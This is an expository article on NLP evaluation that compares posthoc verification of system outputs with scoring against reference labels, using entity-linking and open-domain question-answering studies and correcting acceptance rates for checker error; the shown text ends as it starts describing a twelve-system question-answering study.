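# Checking model outputs versus writing reference labels: how the choice changes the evaluation of NLP systems

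## Two ways to score a model's output

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to translate, answer questions, tag text and do other work with human language. Researchers evaluate such a system by running it on a test set, a fixed collection of items, and scoring its outputs. They usually compare each output with a reference label (also called ground truth or a gold label), which is an answer that a person recorded beforehand. Alternatively, they show the output to a person and ask whether it is acceptable.

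The two methods can score the same answer differently. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the test question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" The reference label is "Peking", but a system answered "Jicheng". A program that compares the two strings finds no match and gives the system no credit. A person with a search engine can find that Jicheng is also a former name of the city and mark the answer right.

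In free-form annotation, a person produces the label from the raw item without seeing a suggested answer, as when writing "Peking" in reply to the bare question. In posthoc verification, a person accepts, corrects or rejects a system's output, as when judging "Jicheng". Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) drew this contrast in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* and argued that the two methods seek similar information but differ in a way that changes the results. They call labels written before scoring "pre-annotations". Below, "pre-annotation" has its other common meaning, which is building reference labels by having people correct machine output.

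Posthoc verification usually gives the higher score. This could be because the reference labels were too narrow, as with Jicheng, or because people tend to accept the output they are shown.

### The metrics

Exact match counts an output as correct only if it is identical to a reference label. Question-answering benchmarks normally ignore differences in capitalization, punctuation and articles, and many accept a match with any of several reference answers.

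Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two. If a document contains 16 names and a system marks 10, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is about 0.62.

Question answering has its own version of F1, which compares the words in an answer with those in the reference. If the reference is "Forbidden City" and the system answers "the Forbidden City in Beijing", exact match gives zero. F1 ignores the article. Two of the four remaining words appear in the reference, and both reference words appear in the answer, so F1 is 0.67. Answers that share some words with the reference therefore get partial credit, but Jicheng, which shares none, still scores zero.

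Under posthoc verification, precision becomes the verification rate, the share of a system's outputs that checkers accept. Recall is harder to measure because checkers who see only outputs cannot notice a correct label that no system proposed. Ding and colleagues estimate it by pooling the accepted outputs from all the systems in the comparison and calculating what share of the pool each system supplied. This estimate still doesn't account for correct labels that every system missed.

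Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same judgement. Raw agreement is misleadingly high when one answer dominates. Two checkers who each accept 95% of items at random, without reading them, will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Chance-corrected statistics such as kappa subtract the agreement expected from chance, then divide by the largest value that difference could take, so these two checkers would get a kappa of about zero.

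### Three uses of checking

People check machine output for different purposes, and what an acceptance rate means depends on the purpose. The simplest purpose is scoring, in which checkers judge a system's outputs and the result describes that system.

Checkers can also audit an existing test set. The researcher shows them the reference labels as if another system had produced them, and the labels they reject may be wrong. Lenient checkers accept some wrong labels, so they overstate a system's performance and miss errors in a test set.

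Pre-annotation produces a new set of reference labels. A machine proposes labels, a person corrects them, and the corrected labels become the standard for later systems. An error the person misses does more lasting damage here, because it lowers the score of every later system that gets the item right and raises the score of any that repeats the mistake. A team that scores a system by verification and then adds the accepted answers to the reference list mixes these purposes and changes the test for everyone who uses it afterwards.

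### What the score measures when checkers make mistakes

A small model makes the disagreement between the methods precise. Let *a* be a system's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that really are acceptable. Checkers accept a share *s* of the acceptable outputs (the true acceptance rate) and a share *f* of the unacceptable ones (the false acceptance rate). Then

verification rate = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

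where *a*·*s* is the good output that passes and (1 − *a*)·*f* is the bad output that passes with it. Epidemiologists use the same equation for disease tests, with *s* as the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* as its specificity. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, set it out for automatic metrics that sort text into adequate and inadequate.

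Checkers with *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.40, values chosen only for illustration, accept 98% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. A system with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 86.4%, and a system at 90% scores 92.2%. Both scores are too high, and the 10-point gap between the systems has shrunk to 5.8 points. This happens because the equation is equivalent to *f* + *a*(*s* − *f*). Even a system that is always wrong scores *f*, and each point of true accuracy adds only *s* − *f* = 0.58 points.

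Smaller gaps between systems need more data to detect. Von Däniken and colleagues calculate that 1,000 ratings from a metric that is right 70% of the time on both good and bad outputs (so *s* − *f* = 0.40) are enough to reliably distinguish two systems that differ by 10 points. For systems 2 points apart, the metric has to be right at least 85% of the time and rate 10,000 outputs.

The same equation applies to scoring against reference labels, because a reference list also accepts some outputs and rejects others. Suppose an incomplete list credits 70% of acceptable answers and 2% of wrong ones, perhaps because a few references are mistaken. The system that gives acceptable answers 80% of the time then scores 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 56.4%.

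| True accuracy | Verification rate (*s* = 0.98, *f* = 0.40) | Score against references (*s* = 0.70, *f* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.8% | 42.8% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 56.4% |
| 90% | 92.2% | 63.2% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 70.0% |

In this example, the system scores 86.4% with the checkers and 56.4% with the references. Most of this 30-point gap comes from the references, which understate the system's accuracy by 23.6 points, while the checkers overstate it by 6.4. But the two scores alone don't establish this, because a true accuracy of 65% would produce the same scores if the checkers accepted about 65% of wrong answers and the references recognised about 86% of right ones. The checkers would then be responsible for most of the gap. A large difference between the two scores therefore shows that at least one method is inaccurate, but identifying which one requires further evidence.

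A checker's errors can also lower the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies LLM judges, which are large language models that replace the human checker, and shows that the error changes direction at a true accuracy of *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*). The raw score is too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it. For a judge with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30, the point is 75%. It is about 95% for the lenient checkers in the table, so nearly every system's score is too high, and about 6% for the incomplete references, so nearly every system's score is too low.

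### Correcting the score

If *s* and *f* are known, solving the equation for *a* recovers the true accuracy:

*a* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the first system above, (0.864 − 0.40)/0.58 gives back 0.80. The formula comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. It cannot be used when *s* equals *f*, because checkers who accept good and bad outputs equally often provide no information about which is which. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) adds that the formula can return values below 0 or above 1, a sign that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed score.

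Estimating *f* and *s* requires outputs that someone has already marked right or wrong independently of the checker. For an LLM judge, human labels can serve this purpose. When the checkers are people, the labels have to come from a more reliable source, such as expert adjudication or outputs made wrong on purpose. An evaluator can mix 100 wrong outputs in with the real ones, without telling the checkers, and count how many they accept. If they accept 40, the estimate of *f* is 0.40. Planted correct outputs give an estimate of *s* in the same way. The planted items need not have the same proportion of right and wrong answers as the system's output, since *f* is computed only from the wrong items and *s* only from the correct ones.

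The planted errors need to resemble the system's own mistakes. If the planted errors are cruder, checkers may catch 80 of the 100, and the evaluator will estimate *f* at 0.20. The correction then lowers the score from 86.4% to 85.1% and leaves most of the inflation in place.

The other difficulty is that small samples make the corrected estimate imprecise. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 people tested positive, and the estimated prevalence falls from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. For a judge with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues find that even with unlimited judged outputs, an evaluator needs about 200 items of known status, split evenly between right and wrong, to get a 95% confidence interval narrower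 than 10 percentage points.

The problem is more serious when the error rates differ between systems. A checker will probably accept more mistakes from a system whose mistakes are fluent, specific and plausible. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time with *f* = 0.40, and system B is right 78% of the time with *f* = 0.60, both with *s* = 0.98. A scores 86.4% and B scores 89.6%, so the worse system leads by 3.2 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 80.0% for A and 85.6% for B. This widens B's lead to 5.6 points, because dividing by *s* − *f* enlarges the error too.

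Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen against the key. A third model, Mistral Large, then judged the written reasoning of both with the final answer removed. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and Gemma was 12.7 points behind on its raw scores. After both models' scores were corrected with rates measured on Qwen alone, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero. The mismatch here was mostly in *s*, but a mismatch in *f* enters the formula in the same way.

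The obvious remedy is to measure *s* and *f* separately for each system. In Fiedler's biology case, this removed the false certainty but left an interval running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It also removes much of the saving, since every new system needs its own set of items with known status.

How often error rates differ this much has to be measured, and studies of automatic checkers give reason for concern. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) compares translation metrics with human ratings and reports systematic differences in how a metric treats different systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) examines software that checks whether text is faithful to its source. It reports that such checkers overstate systems' error rates in some settings and understate them in others, and that there is no way to know beforehand which will happen on a new dataset.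 Reference lists have the same weakness. If one system phrases its answers much as the reference writers did and another does not, more of the first system's correct answers will match the list, which can reverse the ranking.

### Why checkers might accept too much

A high *f* can result from difficulty alone, because some wrong answers are hard to catch and a checker without the right knowledge or enough time will miss them. But two effects from research on judgement suggest that checkers will accept more wrong answers than difficulty alone would explain.

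Anchoring is the influence of a suggested answer on a person's own judgement. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used the word for people's tendency, when estimating a number, to start from an initial value and adjust too little, so that different starting points lead to different answers. Applying the idea to labels extends it, because grammatical tags and Wikipedia links are not numbers that can be adjusted. For labels, the claim must be that seeing one candidate makes others less likely to come to mind or seem right.

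The default effect is the tendency to stay with a preselected option. In *Framing the Default*, Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) list three explanations from the literature: keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as a recommendation, and people prefer to leave things as they are. All three fit a checking task in which accepting takes one click and correcting requires a search. Ding and colleagues think the default effect probably best captures how verification differs from free-form annotation. However, Chandrashekar and Fillon describe mixed results from large field studies and suspect that journals have favoured positive findings.

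An anchored checker believes the suggestion, whereas a checker who follows the default may not have bothered to question it. Making rejection as easy as acceptance should reduce the default effect but do little about anchoring. The natural remedy for anchoring is to have people write their own answer before they see the machine's. Suggestions can raise *s* as well as *f*. For example, few people asked about Beijing's former names would think of Jicheng, so most checkers could accept it only after seeing it suggested.

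### What to ask of each comparison

Evaluators usually choose verification because judging an answer often takes less time than producing one. Whether it saves time overall depends on how long the evaluation stays in use, because a reference label can be used to score any number of later systems without further annotation, while verification requires new judgements whenever a new system produces new outputs.

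Checkers may agree often because the task is clear or because they all accept nearly everything. High agreement is worth much less in the second case, and the raw percentage can't distinguish the two.

The hardest question is validity, or whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Treating a verification rate as accuracy requires some evidence about *f*, which can come from planted errors, from experts who re-judge the accepted outputs, or from comparing people who saw the suggestion with people who did not. A score against references requires evidence about *s*, namely how many acceptable answers the reference list leaves out and whether it leaves out more of one system's than another's.

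## Entity linking: checking predictions and reference labels side by side

Entity linking means finding the words in a text that refer to particular people, places or things and connecting each mention to its entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. Given a match report that begins "France beat Brazil", a system must first mark "France" and "Brazil" as mentions (mention detection), then decide whether each means the country or its national team (disambiguation).

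Under exact match, a link counts as correct only if the system marks the same words as the reference and chooses the same entry. A system gets no credit for marking "Chatham" where the annotator marked "Chatham, New Jersey", for choosing a closely related entry, or for linking a name that the annotator skipped, although all three may be acceptable. Ding and colleagues measured how often people accept such links. Unusually, they also showed their checkers the reference labels, as if a third system had produced them, so the references and the systems were scored on the same scale.

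### How the experiment worked

The experiment used eight datasets. Three are parts of AIDA, a collection of news articles in which two students labelled the entities and the lead researcher settled their disagreements. The other five come from a collection by Guo and Barbosa and cover news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. One of the two systems, E2E (for "end-to-end"), detects and links mentions in a single model. The other, REL (the Radboud Entity Linker), runs a name finder and then a disambiguation model. Both were trained on AIDA-train, so their results on that dataset are a poor guide to how well they handle unfamiliar text.

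| Dataset | Documents | Reference labels | E2E's links | REL's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA-train | 946 | 18,541 | 18,301 | 21,204 |
| AIDA-A | 216 | 4,791 | 4,758 | 5,443 |
| AIDA-B | 231 | 4,485 | 4,375 | 5,086 |
| ACE2004 | 57 | 257 | 1,355 | 1,675 |
| AQUAINT | 50 | 727 | 810 | 925 |
| CLUEWEB | 320 | 11,154 | 12,273 | 23,114 |
| MSNBC | 20 | 656 | 629 | 756 |
| WIKIPEDIA | 345 | 6,793 | 8,141 | 11,184 |
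| Total | 2,185 | 47,404 | 50,642 | 69,387 |

The checkers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a passage with its mentions highlighted, clicked on each mention, opened the linked Wikipedia page and chose one of three actions. "Verify" accepted both the mention and the link. "Modify" kept the mention but required the worker to search for a better page. "Remove" rejected the mention as one that should not have a link. Workers could not add an entity that the source had missed, because Ding and colleagues wanted to keep them focused on checking.

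For each document, a single worker checked all the links from one source, although the researchers split documents longer than 300 characters into smaller tasks. Each worker received 20 tasks, including one control task with three links, and the researchers kept only work from those who passed it. They paid $6,520 for 167,432 judgements, or about 3.9 cents each. At their estimated wage of about $9 an hour, that pays for at most 724 hours of work, or less than 16 seconds per link.

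A source's posthoc precision is its verification rate, and its posthoc recall is the number of its accepted links divided by the number of distinct accepted links from all sources. For example, if the reference labels, E2E and REL had 40, 60 and 70 accepted links, and these came to 100 distinct links, their recall would be 40%, 60% and 70%.

### What the checkers accepted

On every dataset, checkers accepted nearly all the links the two systems proposed, and posthoc precision was far above exact-match precision. Many of the reference sets had verification rates around 90%. E2E's links passed more often than the reference links, even on AIDA-train, whose references it was trained on, though the margin there was small. When checkers objected to a link, they usually changed the Wikipedia page and kept the mention, so most of the errors they saw were in disambiguation.

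Ding and colleagues then compared the pool of accepted links with the references. A pooled link could match a reference completely, share its mention but not its page, overlap with its mention, or fall on words that no reference covered. These omissions were generally the largest source of error in the references, making up 10% to 70% of the pool, depending on the dataset. The ACE2004 references had the highest verification rate, 96.4%, but lacked about 65% of the accepted links.

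The researchers concluded that exact match is too strict and that systems sometimes do better than the people who wrote the references. They recommended softer metrics, like BLEU and ROUGE, which give translations and summaries partial credit for shared words. But their own coverage figures suggest that near misses were not the main problem. Partial credit would help a system that marked "Chatham" instead of "Chatham, New Jersey", but not one that correctly linked a name the annotators had never marked. REL proposed 69,387 links against 47,404 references, so exact match could have credited at most 68% of its links. On ACE2004, exact match could have credited at most 257 of E2E's 1,355 links, or 19%, however good the others were.

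Some of these omissions probably come from documents that had no reference labels. *ChatEL* (Ding, Zeng and Weninger, 2024), a later study of the same dataset, removed empty and repeated documents and kept 35, which still contained 257 mentions. The other 22 of the 57 documents therefore seem to have contributed no reference labels. The task counts on ACE2004 fit this reading, since the references filled only 114 checking tasks while E2E's output filled 318. Every good link in an unlabelled document counts as an omission, although no annotator overlooked anything there. Other researchers normally filter out such documents before scoring.

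The extra links could also be on words that the annotators had chosen not to label. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023), in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, point out that Wikipedia has an article on the word "the", so labelling everything with an entry would cover almost every word of a text. A checker who sees "athlete" linked to the article on athletes has no reason to object, even if the dataset was meant to cover only names. But REL probably added few such links, since across five benchmarks it wrongly linked lower-case words less than once per benchmark on average. Most of its additions were therefore probably capitalized names, which supports the view that the references were incomplete.

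### Two inconsistencies in the published counts

The paper's definition of the verification rate refers to the "verified" column in its main table. That column includes 167,190 of the 167,433 links shown, an acceptance rate of 99.9%. For AQUAINT and MSNBC, it includes every link from all three sources. But the text describes verification rates of around 90% for many datasets and gives 96.4% for ACE2004, where the table counts 256 of 257 references (99.6%) as verified. The column probably counts links that received a usable judgement, whatever that judgement was. If so, the table cannot be used to calculate precision.

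The other inconsistency affects recall. The text gives the size of the ACE2004 pool as 848 links, but the table lists 1,352 verified links for E2E alone and 1,672 for REL. A pool cannot be smaller than a set it includes, and these figures would give E2E a recall of 159% (1,352/848). The 65% omission figure fits the smaller pool. With at least 1,672 links in the pool and only 257 references, about 85% would be missing. The smaller number may exclude some documents or rejected links, but Ding and colleagues do not explain the difference. They released their raw results, so the links can be recounted.

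Acceptance was high on either reading, so neither problem overturns the broad finding. But they make the exact rates unreliable, and the comparison between systems and references depends on differences of a few points.

### How much the high precision shows

Ding and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate, the share of bad links that checkers accept, which is needed to interpret their result. Suppose checkers accept 95% of a system's links and never reject a good one. The system's true precision is 95% if they catch every bad link, about 92% if they miss 40% of the bad ones, and 75% if they miss 80%. The control tasks screened out careless workers, but three links per worker are too few to measure each worker's error rate. If the control links were all correct, a worker who accepted everything would have passed.

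Workers had about 16 seconds per link to open a page and compare it with the passage, and correcting a link took longer than approving it, so the conditions favoured approval. Some common system errors would also have been easy to miss, such as linking a team's name to the place it comes from. Bast and colleagues report that 44% of the articles in AIDA's test set are about sport, and that 9% of its mentions are names that usually mean a place but here mean something else, typically a team. REL chose the wrong entity for an average of 27.1% of such mentions on the benchmarks where they were common. At that rate, about 2% of all mentions in the test set would be linked to a country or city instead of its team.

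A hurried checker who sees "France" linked to the article on the country may well accept it, even when the text means the football team. Current language models make the same mistake. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini linked "England" to the country in passages that clearly described a match, even when the football team was among its options.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the links are for. A reader who wants background may be satisfied with the article on England, whereas a program that compiles team results needs the team. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a verifiable answer is different from the correct one. Their precision is therefore best read as the share of links that people found acceptable at a glance. That is useful for some applications, but it doesn't show that the exact-match score was wrong by the full difference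 between the two scores.

### Whether the systems beat the references

Checking the references in the same way avoids part of this problem, because equal leniency towards all three sources would not change their ranking. The researchers also randomly assigned workers to combinations of source and document, so no source should have had more lenient checkers than another.

But the three sources did not label the same mentions. A system can skip a difficult name, and both systems added thousands of links that the references lacked. Suppose that a system and the references each have a verification rate of 90% on 1,000 shared mentions, and that the system also links 500 easy names, of which checkers accept 98%. The system's overall rate rises to 92.7%, although it did no better than the references on the shared mentions. A stronger test would show checkers both links for each mention where the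 system and the reference disagree, in random order and without revealing which is the reference.

Some of the references were also produced wholly or partly by software. *ChatEL* describes those in CLUEWEB and WIKIPEDIA as automatically extracted, and these two datasets supply 38% of all the reference labels in the experiment. Bast and colleagues report that the creator of MSNBC ran his own entity linker on the articles and corrected its output by hand, which is pre-annotation. Beating the references on these three datasets therefore does not show that a system is better than people working from the raw text. AIDA provides the fairest evidence for that claim, and Ding and colleagues describe the margin there as small.

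A rejection rate is also easy to mistake for an error rate. *ChatEL* cites the experiment and an earlier study by the same group as evidence that at least 10% of AIDA's disambiguation labels are probably wrong, but elsewhere it cites the same two studies for a minimum of 5%. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, checkers who rejected 60% of the wrong labels and 7% of the right ones would still reject about 10% of the whole set. To find the true error rate, experts would need to review the rejected labels and a sample of the accepted ones.

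### Agreement and cost

Each document had one checker per source, so a link that appeared in all three sources was judged by three checkers. Ding and colleagues used these links to measure agreement. In most cases all three checkers accepted the link, and two or more declined it in less than 5% of cases. The researchers call this agreement drastically higher than that on free-form annotation, which they put at 16% among three annotators and 26% between two.

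Those baseline figures come from the group's earlier dataset of Reddit posts, so the text differs as well as the method. The sample also favours verification, because it contains only links on which two systems and the references agreed, probably the easiest ones. Chance agreement is more likely in verification too. Free-form annotators will rarely agree by accident, because they choose which words to mark and then pick a page from among millions. But if three checkers each accepted 90% of links at random, two or more would decline a given link only 2.8% of the time, which is well within the reported figure.

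Free-form agreement can also be much higher than it was on the Reddit data. For *CADEL* (2026), a collection of Japanese administrative documents, two annotators independently labelled the same ten documents. Their agreement on proper names had an F1 of 0.825 to 0.846, even though a match required identical words and the same entity type. For descriptive phrases that are not names, F1 was only 0.522 to 0.547. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which mentions annotators have to label, and a fair comparison of the two methods would have to use the same texts and instructions for both.

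Ding and colleagues did not also have workers label their items from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether checking was cheaper or more reliable than labelling. Checking cost 3.9 cents per link. At that price, judging one more system on all eight datasets would cost about $2,000 if it proposed as many links as E2E and $2,700 if it proposed as many as REL. They argue that a few thousand dollars is reasonable in a field that spends millions on training models. They also collected the pages that workers substituted for rejected links but did not analyse them. Comparing those pages with the references would have given some evidence of what the workers thought the right answer was.

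In the 2022 workshop version, Ding and colleagues dropped the agreement analysis, the coverage figure, the limitations and the recommendations. That version still lists as findings the 10% to 70% omission range and "substantial disagreement" among annotators about which labels were good enough, but its readers cannot check either claim against the analysis behind it. The claim of substantial disagreement is also hard to reconcile with the preprint, where all three workers approved most of the links in the agreement analysis.

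### Writing better references instead

If references are incomplete and too narrow, researchers can also repair them. Bast and colleagues did this after observing that many mentions have more than one defensible link. For example, "American" in "American athlete" could link to the separate Wikidata entries for the country, its citizens or the language, because Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia, has no entry for the property of being American. Most benchmarks accept only one of these links.

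The team built two new benchmarks, Wiki-Fair from 80 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and News-Fair from 40 news articles. Two of the researchers labelled three consecutive paragraphs in each article, and the systems could read the whole article for context. To define what counts as an entity, the team listed types, such as occupations, and labelled everything that belonged to one of them. They linked to Wikidata because it has about ten times as many entries as Wikipedia, so a system is less likely to lose credit for finding an entity that the reference writers could not have chosen.

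Two kinds of label make the scoring more forgiving. Alternative labels list several acceptable answers for the same words. For "Chatham, New Jersey", a system can link the whole phrase to the town, or link "Chatham" to the town and "New Jersey" to the state. The second answer counts as one correct link, but only if both parts are right. Optional labels cover dates, quantities and other expressions that researchers disagree about. Linking one of these correctly does not change a system's score.

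| | Wiki-Fair | News-Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mentions | 1,482 | 359 |
| Optional | 447 (30%) | 84 (23%) |
| With alternative labels | 118 (8%) | 22 (6%) |
| No entry in the knowledge base | 132 (9%) | 49 (14%) |

Without the alternatives, and with only the longer mention labelled, the systems' average F1 was 5.2% lower on Wiki-Fair and 3.7% lower on News-Fair. These differences directly estimate how much one source of strictness lowers scores, and they are small compared with the gap that Ding and colleagues found. Over the two new benchmarks and three older ones, the best system, ReFinED, averaged 73.3% F1 and REL averaged 67.7%. When REL detected a mention correctly, it chose the right entity 83.0% of the time. The texts differ from those in the verification experiment, and some of REL's errors arose because its 2014 copy of Wikipedia lacked newer entries. Still, REL made many errors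 when judged against careful reference labels that allowed alternatives, even though crowd workers had accepted almost all of its output.

Bast and colleagues also found faults in the older reference labels. AIDA marks 20% of its test mentions as having no entry in the knowledge base. ReFinED linked many of these anyway, and on inspection its links were often correct, probably because the knowledge base was incomplete when the annotators labelled the data. In MSNBC, the annotators labelled "U.S." in "U.S. builder" but not in "U.S. helicopter". Bast and colleagues also summarise an earlier analysis by Brasoveanu and colleagues, who classified the errors of four systems on three benchmarks and attributed most of them to the annotators.

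*Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar remedy, a "flexible" reference set with up to three links for overlapping stretches of text. This lets a tool that recognises only "steering" in "nosewheel steering" get credit for linking it to the general concept. As with Wiki-Fair, the method works only for alternatives that the annotators foresee, whereas a checker can also accept unforeseen answers.

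Repaired reference labels can still be reused. For example, the University of Freiburg's *GRASP entity linking results* use version 2.0 of Wiki-Fair and News-Fair to evaluate recent language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.7.

### Later checks of the references

The Notre Dame group that ran the verification experiment has since gone back to exact match for its main results. *ChatEL* tests a method for entity linking with language models on ten datasets in which the mentions are already marked, and it compares each predicted name with the reference name. For two small datasets, human experts also reviewed every prediction counted as an error. After this review, F1 rose by 2.2% on KORE50, a set of short and deliberately ambiguous sentences, and by 2.8% on ACE2004. The datasets have 144 and 257 mentions, so these gains amount to about three and seven changed verdicts.

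These gains are much smaller than the difference between exact match and verification in 2021. One reason is that the mentions were fixed in advance, so names missing from the references could not lower the score. The review also covered only answers that had failed to match, so it could only raise the score. Links that agreed with a mistaken reference still counted as correct.

In *EntGPT*, Ding, Poudel and colleagues (2024) estimate that wrong references account for about a third of their system's errors, and they describe these judgements as their own opinion. Such opinions can conflict. For the mention "Stefani" in KORE50, the reference is Lady Gaga, whose given name is Stefani, but the system chose Gwen Stefani. Ding and colleagues class this as a serious error by the system. In *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025), whose own system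 gave the same answer, call Gwen Stefani clearly more accurate and count the reference as wrong. They conclude that their system's true performance may be higher than its score. The two teams agree on other cases, such as one where the reference is Steve Jobs and both prefer Apple. But researchers who know which answer came from their own system are poorly placed to settle doubtful cases, even if they are experts.

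The standard a reviewer applies can change a system's score. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of historical texts, examined 100 predictions from four datasets that the references had marked as false. Eighteen were exactly right, and most of these had been marked as false because annotators had wrongly recorded that the entity had no entry. Another 23 were related to the reference, such as a broader or narrower entity. For a system with an exact-match accuracy of 70%, the same proportions would raise the score to 75.4% if only the exact answers counted and to 82.3% if the related ones counted too. A crowd worker judging whether a link is appropriate could reasonably apply either standard.

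Automatic checks can find some reference errors without anyone having to approve a suggestion. *OntoKG* (2026) used the types recorded in Wikidata to audit AIDA and CleanCoNLL, a 2023 re-annotation of the same news articles. The audit confirmed 180 errors in AIDA, most of which CleanCoNLL had already corrected, and 23 in CleanCoNLL. The re-annotation had introduced many of the 23 by relabelling airports, museums and other physical places as organisations. The audit also found 30 faulty links. In 22 of them, both datasets pointed to a disambiguation page, which lists the possible meanings of a name and is not an entity. A type-based check will miss a link to the wrong person or town, so these counts are a minimum.

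Despite these findings, matching against references remains the standard way to compare entity linkers. Polat and colleagues report scores on nine datasets, including AIDA-B and versions of WIKIPEDIA and CLUEWEB. Their best configuration averages 88.5% F1. The highest score from any configuration is 92.3% on AIDA-B but only 78.8% on the CLUEWEB data, where the references were extracted automatically. The lower score could reflect harder text or a larger share of bad labels, and the match score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

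*Auto-Features* (2026) nearly repeats the 2021 design, with language models as the checkers. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra judged 1,445 automatically proposed links between phrases in car adverts and a catalogue of features. Claude accepted 98.5% of the links and GPT 97.7%, and they agreed on 98.6%. Two judges with those acceptance rates would agree on about 96.3% by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.6. The judges were told to reject a link only when confident it was wrong, and they could not see links the system had missed. The authors therefore warn against reading the 98% as precision.

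## Open-domain question answering: judging answers that miss the reference

In open-domain question answering, a system has to find or recall the answer to a factual question without being given a passage. Every test question has at least one reference answer, so annotators cannot skip an item as they skipped names in entity linking, but they can leave out acceptable answers, as they left out Jicheng. Since 1999, researchers have dealt with this by having people judge system answers, and they have often kept the accepted answers to score later systems.

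### TREC's assessors and answer patterns

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) added a question-answering track in 1999. Each system returned up to five ranked answers per question and named a supporting document for each. Human assessors judged every distinct pair of answer and document. A system earned 1 point for a question if its first correct answer was ranked first, 1/2 if it was ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on. From the second year, assessors also marked an answer "unsupported" if it was right but the document did not show that it was. As TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains, the organisers reported a strict score that counted these answers as wrong and a lenient score that counted them as right.

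*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) studied whether this kind of judging was reliable. Assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but comparisons between systems stayed stable.

The judgements were harder to reuse than in document retrieval, where every document has an identifier and a program can check whether assessors have already judged it. Two question-answering systems rarely return the same string, and a program cannot easily determine whether the difference matters. TREC offers answer patterns as a partial solution. These are regular expressions, which describe a family of strings, and a new answer counts as correct if it matches one. For the Beijing question, a pattern might accept any answer containing "Peking" or "Peiping". It would also accept "Beijing was never called Peking", and it would reject "Jicheng"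 unless the person writing the pattern had thought of it or seen it in an earlier submission. Patterns also don't check the supporting document, so the strict and lenient scores become the same.

### The EfficientQA competition

EfficientQA was a 2020 competition for question-answering systems, most of which had to fit within a memory limit. Its questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and had up to five reference answers each. The organisers promised on the competition's web page, *Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*, that human judgement would decide the final ranking.

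In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), three raters judged each answer. Each rater first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, then decided whether it was ambiguous, and then rated the answer as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. "Possibly correct" meant that the answer was right under some interpretation of the question. A rating stood only if at least two of the three raters supported it.

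| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Definitely or possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| BUT R2-D2 | 47.3% | 59.0% | 70.3% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

The paper reports gains as percentages of the exact-match score, so the rise from 54.0% to 65.8% appears as a 21.9% gain. On average, the eight systems gained 10.3 percentage points under the strict standard and 21.4 under the loose one. Both standards are defensible, and switching from the strict to the loose one changed scores about as much as switching from exact match to strict human judgement.

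Human judgement also reversed some close results. NAVER RDR trailed UCLNLP-FB by 1.4 points on exact match but led it by 2.8 on the strict human score, which changed the winner among systems under 500 megabytes. UCLNLP-FB answers a question by finding the most similar question in a stored list and returning the answer paired with it. Some of the stored answers came from the Natural Questions training data, so UCLNLP-FB's correct answers may have been more likely to use the references' wording.

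### Twelve systems and two blind judges

To study the problem in more detail, Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 systems on 301 questions drawn at random from the 3,610 in the Natural Questions test set. Ten systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, which answered without searching. The zero-shot version received only the question, while the few-shot version first received 64 example questions with their answers.

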